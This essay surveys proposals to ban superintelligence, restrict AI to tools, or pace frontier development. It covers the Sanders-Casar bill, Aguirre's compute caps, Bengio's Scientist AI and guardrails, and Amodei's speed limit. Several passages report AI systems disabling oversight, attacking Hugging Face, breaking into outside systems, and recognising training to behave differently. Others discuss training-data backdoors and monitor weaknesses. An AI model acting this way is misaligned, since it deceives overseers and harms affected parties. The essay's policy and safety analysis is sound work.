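In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions address the arguments from risk and consent, respectively.

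The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent AI scientists, along with five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. So did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. More than 100,000 people have now signed. Bannon and Rice share few political causes, so their support suggests that worry about superintelligence is not yet partisan. But agreeing on a law would be harder than agreeing on this single sentence, which doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how.

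The institute released a national poll of Americans on the same day as evidence about public buy-in. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same poll, 73% supported robust regulation of AI, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated development.

The 64% figure is evidence that most Americans want proof of safety before superintelligence is developed. It is weaker evidence that they want a ban, since most people would probably want such proof for any powerful technology, and some may expect scientists to supply it soon. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not endorse the status quo, which could include people who had no opinion or wanted only modest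 rules. The poll also surveyed only Americans, although the risk would fall on everyone.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026 would turn the demand for a ban into criminal law. It contains three separate restrictions:

| Type of system | What the bill would forbid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Developing or deploying it | Permanently |
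| Any system with a "precursor" trait | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying it | As long as it has the trait |
| Advanced AI: 10<sup>25</sup> or more training operations | Further development | Until a new department is fully staffed and has set rules |

The pause would affect more than the newest models. Outside researchers estimate that even GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once, and afterwards any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public. The length of the pause would depend partly on the president, who would choose the department's leaders and could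 shorten the pause by hurrying out permissive rules or extend it by leaving posts empty.

Under the bill, a person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

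The rule on precursors has drawn the most detailed criticism. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the capacities to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to get around restrictions and hack computers, to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A system needs only one of these traits to fall under the rule. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw current models on the day it took effect.

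The sponsors might answer that companies could remove the offending capability and keep the model. The department would supervise such removals, according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Removal might work for knowledge of nerve agents, but it's harder to see how it would work for AI research, because a model that can repair a shop's payment system has many of the skills needed to improve another model. According to Reason, reckless violations would be crimes as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could be at risk without having meant to build anything forbidden.

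Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends. Some groups worried about superintelligence have not endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Members of the British Parliament have proposed their own ban, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

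Casar has since begun promoting a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. He has some support from a November 2026 METR estimate, cited by Reason, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. But a narrower bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions the term once and never defines it. A coding assistant that makes researchers 5% faster presumably doesn't "greatly accelerate" their work, but one that doubles their speed might.

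### Permanent or conditional

The Statement sets two conditions for lifting its ban. The findings of Sanders's earlier data-centre bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*) quote both, but the September bill has no conditions for lifting its ban.

None of the arguments above supports a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The argument from a 10% risk no longer applies once research has made the risk small enough, and the argument from consent no longer applies once people agree. Russell denied that the Statement was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Anyone who favours a permanent ban has to think either that superintelligence could never be safe or that people shouldn't want it even if it were. Some of the Statement's signatories seem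 to hold one of these views. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary.

There is also a practical argument for making the ban permanent. A conditional ban gives companies a reason to fund safety research, since success would reopen the market to them, but an equally strong reason to manufacture a consensus. They also employ many of the scientists who would have to agree. The Statement sets no threshold for "broad" or "strong". If nine in ten researchers approved but Hinton and Bengio did not, people would dispute whether the condition had been met, and whoever settled the dispute would have enormous power.

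Under Sanders and Casar's bill, companies would instead have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. Any later Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban, so the two bans differ more in what it would take to end them than in how long they would last.

### Whether anyone can define it

A court has to be able to tell what a ban covers, and critics object that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough. Sanders and Casar's main test is whether a system exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Suppose a system outperforms every expert in law, medicine and programming but cannot run a small shop without going bankrupt. Whether it passes the test depends on the list of domains, which could include shopkeeping as a single domain or count buying, pricing, hiring and bookkeeping separately.

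A company might also discover that it had broken the law only after building the forbidden system, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. A ban that carried prison sentences could also fail in American courts, which can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

Laws can work without a sharp boundary. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but does not define them. Governments have argued over experiments with a tiny yield, but setting off a bomb under a desert clearly counts. Likewise, a system that could run every company and laboratory in the country better than the people there now would be superintelligent on any definition. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop developers before they build a system that clearly qualifies.

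Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). *A Narrow Path*, a plan he and colleagues published in 2024, also prohibits more specific things that could lead to superintelligence, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment their developers confine them to. This reduces the need for a perfect definition, because inspectors could test for these without first settling what superintelligence is.

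This is a good reply, but it works better for some capabilities than for others. A system either gets out of a sealed test environment or it doesn't, whereas speeding up research is a matter of degree. Listing precursors also moves the ban closer to products that people already use, which is Reason's complaint about Sanders and Casar's bill. When the target is vaguer, legislators have to draw the line earlier to be safe, so the ban will cover more harmless AI.

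A compute threshold is clearer, because a company can count its training operations and usually knows the total in advance. But compute measures ability only indirectly. Better methods can get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous systems each year. The yearly adjustment in Sanders and Casar's bill would help. According to a summary on Congress Docket, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition of advanced AI, which Congress would have to approve.

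Licensing gives developers fair warning better than any statutory definition could. If a company has to submit its plans first, as Sanders and Casar propose, officials can tell it whether to go ahead, and its engineers don't have to guess whether a jury would find their work illegal. Drug companies already need permission before they test a new medicine on people, and the statute doesn't have to list every dangerous molecule. Under licensing, the definition would mainly guide officials, who would need to understand the technology and be able to refuse a powerful company. The definition would still have to be clear enough for a court to convict a developer who never applied for a license.

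## The case for building tools instead of autonomous agents

Supporters of tool AI think people can have most of the benefits of advanced AI without building autonomous superintelligence. One example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions, but it cannot order a chemical or email anyone. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He thinks scientists and doctors with such tools could achieve almost everything people hope to get from AGI.

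Tools would probably achieve the same benefits more slowly than autonomous agents. Aguirre admits that a cure for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. The claim that almost everyone would benefit is plausible if the delay is a few years, but not if it is several decades, because many people now alive would die before then. His case therefore depends on how much tools can do without autonomous agents. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models no bigger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth.

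### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre's rules depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | No requirements | Possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), depending on its use |
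| Strong in two | Registration with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is low, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Any system above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These rules would technically let a developer build AGI, but Aguirre believes nobody knows how to control such a system, so in practice the guarantee would prevent it. The last row applies even to a system that only answers questions, so Aguirre would limit tools' abilities as well as their autonomy.

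His first cap limits training to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than any developer had used when he wrote in March 2025. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would start at a hundredth of that. His second cap limits a running system to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do by his figures. Companies would have to report any model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training or 10<sup>18</sup> per second in use. If a company used a huge model to teach a small one, the huge model's training would count towards the small one's total. Otherwise companies could get around the cap by releasing only the small model.

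Better methods would make the caps less effective over time, as they would any compute threshold. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10<sup>27</sup> operations what had once taken nearly 100 times as many. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps to hold the ability of permitted systems steady, and each reduction would subject more companies to them.

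New regulations take years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. Under fault-based liability, a victim has to show that somebody was careless. Aguirre would make developers and operators of AGI strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm however careful they had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could sue any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases would be crimes. A company could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the compute caps.

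Strict liability would give companies a good reason to sell a medical adviser instead of an autonomous doctor. It would do much less to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to bring a lawsuit, and a company that expected any disaster to bankrupt it would have little extra reason to avoid a larger one. Aguirre agrees that liability cannot replace regulation for risks on that scale.

Instead of AGI, he would build narrow expert systems, general systems no more capable than people, and "oracles" that answer questions without acting. Developers could combine these into larger systems whose parts people can monitor. The developer of any system that did act by itself would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that figure, as aircraft makers do. He also wants a government programme, on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, to develop secure chips and to prove mathematically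 that features such as an off-switch work.

### Why autonomy matters

Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy without assuming superintelligence. They find that the more control people give an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems, but a machine with authority to retaliate might have started a nuclear war.

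The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. It is a weaker reason to ban every fully autonomous agent, because many agents could do little damage. An agent that writes and runs its own code to sort holiday photographs on a computer with no internet connection can at worst lose the photographs.

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments of uneven quality. The best is that AI systems already try to escape human control. They cite experiments in which researchers strongly nudged frontier models to pursue a goal, and the models tried to disable their oversight mechanisms. When the paper appeared in 2025, a sceptic could reply that the researchers had provoked this behaviour. That reply is weaker after the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that in the incidents of 2026, nobody had specified the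 goals that the agents coordinated to pursue.

Another of their arguments would hold even if AI systems never developed goals of their own. An attacker can make a network misbehave in chosen situations, and perform normally in all others, by adding altered examples to its training data, sometimes fewer than 50. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A person who reviews the system's actions has a chance of noticing the misbehavior, which would continue without oversight.

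Some of the other ten are weak. Job losses are a reason to worry about tools too, since a lawyer with an excellent research tool may need fewer assistants. Adewumi and colleagues also note that the number of AI incidents counted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from under 100 to over 600 soon after ChatGPT was released. But the count comes from press reports, and by then many more people were using AI and writing about it.

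Neither paper goes as far as Aguirre. Adewumi and colleagues say they do not oppose autonomous AI as long as humans responsibly oversee it, and they let developers decide what oversight each use needs. A company with one supervisor for a thousand agents could claim to meet that standard. Their arguments therefore support human oversight better than they support building only tools.

### Scientist AI

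Aguirre would mostly keep today's kind of AI but limit its size and use, while Yoshua Bengio wants to change how developers train it. Developers first train today's language models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people like. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that both stages can produce goals nobody intended. People protect themselves and sometimes lie, so a model that imitates them well may do the same. A model rewarded for approval may learn to flatter or deceive.

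Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's kidneys:

1. The world model takes the trial results and proposes two theories. It gives an 80% probability to the theory that the drug is safe for nearly everyone, and 20% to the theory that it harms people with this patient's condition.
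2. The inference machine estimates the chance of kidney damage under each theory, say 1% if the first is true and 50% if the second is.
3. It weights each estimate by the probability of the theory: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

A system that simply adopted the likeliest theory would have told the doctor 1%. In general, adding over all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

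No computer could list every theory about a serious question, so in practice a neural network would learn to approximate the sum.

Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs intelligence, goals and a means of affecting the world to be dangerous. Scientist AI, which combines a world model with an inference machine, would have the intelligence but few means of acting, because it outputs only probabilities. They argue that neither part should acquire goals. The world model is trained on how well its theories explain data that people have already collected, so it gains nothing from changing the world. Given those theories, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained inference machine could not choose an answer for its effect on people. The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan difficult.

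Yudkowsky worries about predictions that come true because people hear them, such as a forecast of defeat that keeps a candidate's supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system about an imaginary world where it does not exist or has no influence, so that making a self-fulfilling prediction would not improve its accuracy.

The argument is weakest where it assumes a "perfectly trained" network. A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, and its errors might follow a harmful pattern. Bengio and colleagues reply that more compute brings the network closer to the correct probabilities, so Scientist AI should become safer as it grows, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous. If they are right, that would be a great advantage, but a regulator still wouldn't know how close any particular system has come.

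Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, a check on what agents do. When an agent proposes an action, such as deleting a database, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the software would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

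The guardrail would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the guardrail correctly judges 99% of both harmful and harmless actions. It would probably stop all 10 harmful actions, but also about 1,000 harmless ones. The company would then be tempted to loosen the guardrail.

### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Early backers included the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada.

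LawZero has published more than it has built. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), its most important publication, presents a mathematical safety argument. The paper calls the system that estimates probabilities the Predictor, and adds an "Explainer" that suggests relevant hypotheses for the Predictor to consider. The argument depends on two requirements.

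First, developers would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If a website says that a diet cures cancer, they would record that the website made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the diet works. The Predictor could then learn from human writing without adopting the opinions or goals in it.

The second requirement, "consequence invariance", is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A chatbot, by contrast, may get better ratings when it flatters its users and so learn to flatter more.

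Bengio and colleagues prove from these requirements and some further assumptions that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions to get a harmful plan past its own guardrail. As a rough illustration, if a deception needed 50 particular wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the odds against it would be 10<sup>50</sup> to 1. But a network's errors are rarely independent, since a single false belief can make thousands of answers wrong. The actual proof is more careful, but it still relies on two assumptions that sceptics are likely to challenge first: that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them.

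The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe what the rewritten data must be like but provide no finished method for producing it, and correctly rewriting a large part of the internet would be very hard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

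*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as agents. It also argues that an AI that predicts the world but cannot model itself is a philosophically difficult idea. The 2026 design does not depend on the AI being unable to model itself. Its Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, which the guardrail requires, but training never rewards it for causing those effects.

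LawZero researchers have also experimented on existing language models. They disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it had been processing at the time. All the models they tested could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers switch off signals this way during training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained and behave better during training than in use.

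LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article by Be Giant. Until then, the case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

In Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents*, the danger comes from the tool's advice. Suppose a hospital asks a very capable AI planner for the best way to end its drug shortages with the money, staff and equipment it has. The planner is part of that equipment, and perhaps the most useful part, since it could watch the stock all night and negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once. For almost any goal, Armstrong argues, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might not make this explicit. It could have the staff consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so closely,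 that the AI was in effect running the pharmacy.

One reader replied that people can tell a tool to do a limited task and then stop, and that the tool would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The answer was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but that plan could be to turn the tool into an agent.

A better reply is that somebody has to accept the plan. If the plan puts the AI in charge of ordering, the hospital can refuse, or ask for the best plan that leaves its pharmacists in charge. Scientist AI would help, because it could also honestly estimate what might go wrong. But Yudkowsky's point about approval applies here too, since people may not see that a complicated plan would give the AI control. Armstrong's argument also explains why people will keep wanting to turn tools into agents. The AI will often do the job better if they let it act.

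### A predictor in a loop

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program, like Tallinn's, that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out its answers.

They answer that developers can put a guardrail inside the loop, keep the model secure, and rely on the law to deter anyone from removing it. The resulting agent would also be safer in one respect, because if the Predictor has no hidden goals, the agent's goal comes from its user and anyone can read it in the program. But the user might choose a bad goal or describe a good one carelessly, and a thief who copied the model could leave the guardrail out.

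LawZero itself is now researching "agentic extensions" of Scientist AI. In the 2026 design, ordinary code that people can inspect controls when the system searches the web or uses another tool, and the guardrail checks the results. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but it means LawZero no longer aims only to replace agents with tools.

Aguirre deals with the loop through his definitions. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if developers could easily make it so, and a "passive" system has to remain passive even after modest modification. His rules for AGI would therefore cover a highly capable general adviser that anyone could easily turn into an agent, which may rule out the most useful tool. Aguirre admits that very capable general systems are hard to keep passive. He suggests training them to plan only a short way ahead or to avoid questions about what to do, but people often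 want answers to those questions most.

### Malicious users

An AI that remains a tool will still help bad people as readily as good ones. Aguirre observes that someone who wants a chemical weapon today needs enough money to hire a team of chemists and has to persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A powerful tool would supply the chemists' skill, so that person would no longer have to persuade anyone. Scientist AI has the same problem, because its honest estimate of which recipe would work is what a poisoner needs. Only the guardrail would withhold that estimate, and whoever runs the system controls the guardrail.

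Aguirre thinks better versions of today's methods for making models refuse such requests may be enough, as long as companies control who uses the models. He would strictly limit the publication of powerful models, because people with a copy can usually remove the safeguards. But he says tools are "probably manageable" at least while they remain about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. Frontier models are now far more capable, so his assessment no longer covers the tools that companies would want to sell.

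Criminals could misuse agents as well as tools, and agents would save them more work, so the risk of misuse is no reason to prefer agents. Tools still need many of the same controls as agents, including secure storage, checks on users and limits on what developers publish.

Those controls do little when the malicious user owns the system. A dictator could use an excellent predictor to identify citizens likely to protest. An agent with good values might refuse to help him, but supporters of tools want to avoid AI that can refuse its owner, because it is harder for anyone to control. Aguirre's answer is for public bodies and non-profit organisations to develop more AI, so that fewer powerful systems belong to a handful of companies. That might help in a democracy, but a dictator would also control the public bodies.

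### What would count as success

The best evidence for this view would be a non-agentic system that matches agents at work people pay for. A fair trial would give two teams the same jobs, such as repairing software, researching a legal case and finding promising drugs. One team would use agents, and the other a system that only gives answers. The trial would compare the quality and full cost of the finished work, including the wages of the people who carry out the system's advice.

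Tools should compete well with agents when the customer wants an answer, such as a protein structure from AlphaFold. They compete less well when the customer wants a task done, such as repairing a shop's payment system. If a tool proposes a repair as good as a coding agent's but requires two hours of a programmer's time, it costs more than the agent unless her attention prevents expensive mistakes. The cost difference grows with the length of the job, and agents are taking on increasingly long jobs.

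If LawZero's first product, a guardrail, reliably blocks harmful actions without stopping too many harmless ones, it will make agents safer to use. That would be valuable, but it would probably also lead companies to use more agents, and it wouldn't show that people can do without them.

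## The case for building it at a controlled pace

Several leaders of AI companies want to keep building more capable systems, including autonomous ones, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They want neither a ban nor a future limited to tools. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has defended this view at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) and its Part 2 (30 November). He has a large financial interest in the question, since Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq eleven days before Part 2 appeared.

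### Why slow down, and why not stop

In Part 2, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. If he is right, better work could reduce a 10% risk of extinction.

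In 2023 Amodei saw no need to slow down for that work, according to Ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק*. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could set up lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. They would also have more time to test models and study what happens inside them.

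An incident at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, suggests that developers need more time. An early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Ynet reports that Anthropic did not discover this until August. But Amodei also assumes that researchers can learn from today's models how to control much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later (quoted in Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026).

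The first reason counts only against an American pause that China doesn't join. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. This is a serious gap, because Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if he changed his mind means little unless he says what would change it.

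Slowing down also uses up America's lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is less than the year or two he wants to gain, so America would need a longer lead or China would have to slow down too. Amodei wants to pursue both, by keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and protecting American models from theft, while negotiating with Beijing, which agreed to a dialogue on AI in September.

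Amodei also relies on setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

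### From three steps to five principles

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. They could publish what they found, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad.

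The second step was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so the US government would have to grant them an exemption. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. It might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

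Part 2 turns to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed outside body tests each model. The authorities can block its training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
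3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits independent evaluators like those at Anthropic.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model may not help improve its successors until a waiting period has passed.
5. **Pacing.** The authorities can halt the training or use of any model that reaches a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

These go further than what Amodei wanted in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for a power to block AI deployment, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. He added that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material.

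The extension to internal use matters because a model that helps build its successor does so inside the company, perhaps months before its own release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but would not slow recursive self-improvement.

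Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule.

### How the speed limit works

Suppose a company finishes training a model called B on 1 March, and the law requires a 90-day wait. Until 30 May, its researchers may not use B to write training code or design experiments for the next model, C. They can work on C themselves, with help from an older model, A. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety work, so they can also use B to look for security holes or study alignment. The wait does not stop the company from selling B, although one of the other principles might.

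Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. The wait is meant to let people study B before it shapes C. If B has learned to cheat on tests, for example, researchers have a chance to notice before B helps write the tests for C.

The wait also limits how many times a year AI can improve itself. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of a new model helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. But the wait doesn't limit how much each round achieves. If every new model doubled the speed of research, four rounds would make research 16 times as fast.

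Two parts of the rule would be hard to write into law. The wait covers only models with much greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by advancing in small steps. After ten models, each 5% better than the last by some measure, the total improvement is 63%. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that was subject to the wait. The exception for safety work is harder to police. A model that finds a fault in the training code may make its successor both safer and more capable, and someone has to decide whether the exception covers that work.

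### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investors. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would make all American companies wait. The short wait is therefore consistent with what he asks of Congress, but two weeks is not long to study a new frontier model.

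Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei says he will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough. He denies that any incident prompted it. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

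Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he wanted the industry to gain a year or two, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. He still believes the company moved something, because its share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. He makes a similar complaint about the 14 days, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and Amodei doesn't say that anyone checks the records.

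Evaluators could check them. Six researchers from METR have had employee-like access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But this arrangement has limits. When METR estimated in November how fast Anthropic's models are improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as Tech Trenches notes. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators do not yet have the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

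### Who else supports pacing

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to the list copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and 267 signatories withheld their names. The concern therefore extends beyond Anthropic. But Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, so signing it does not commit anyone to slowing down.

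Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. OpenAI had paused some of its own training that summer. On 30 November, the day of Part 2, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement, which Altman introduced by writing, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and wants other companies to make the same commitment. The statement gives no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so it's hard to see how anyone could tell whether a company had kept the commitment.

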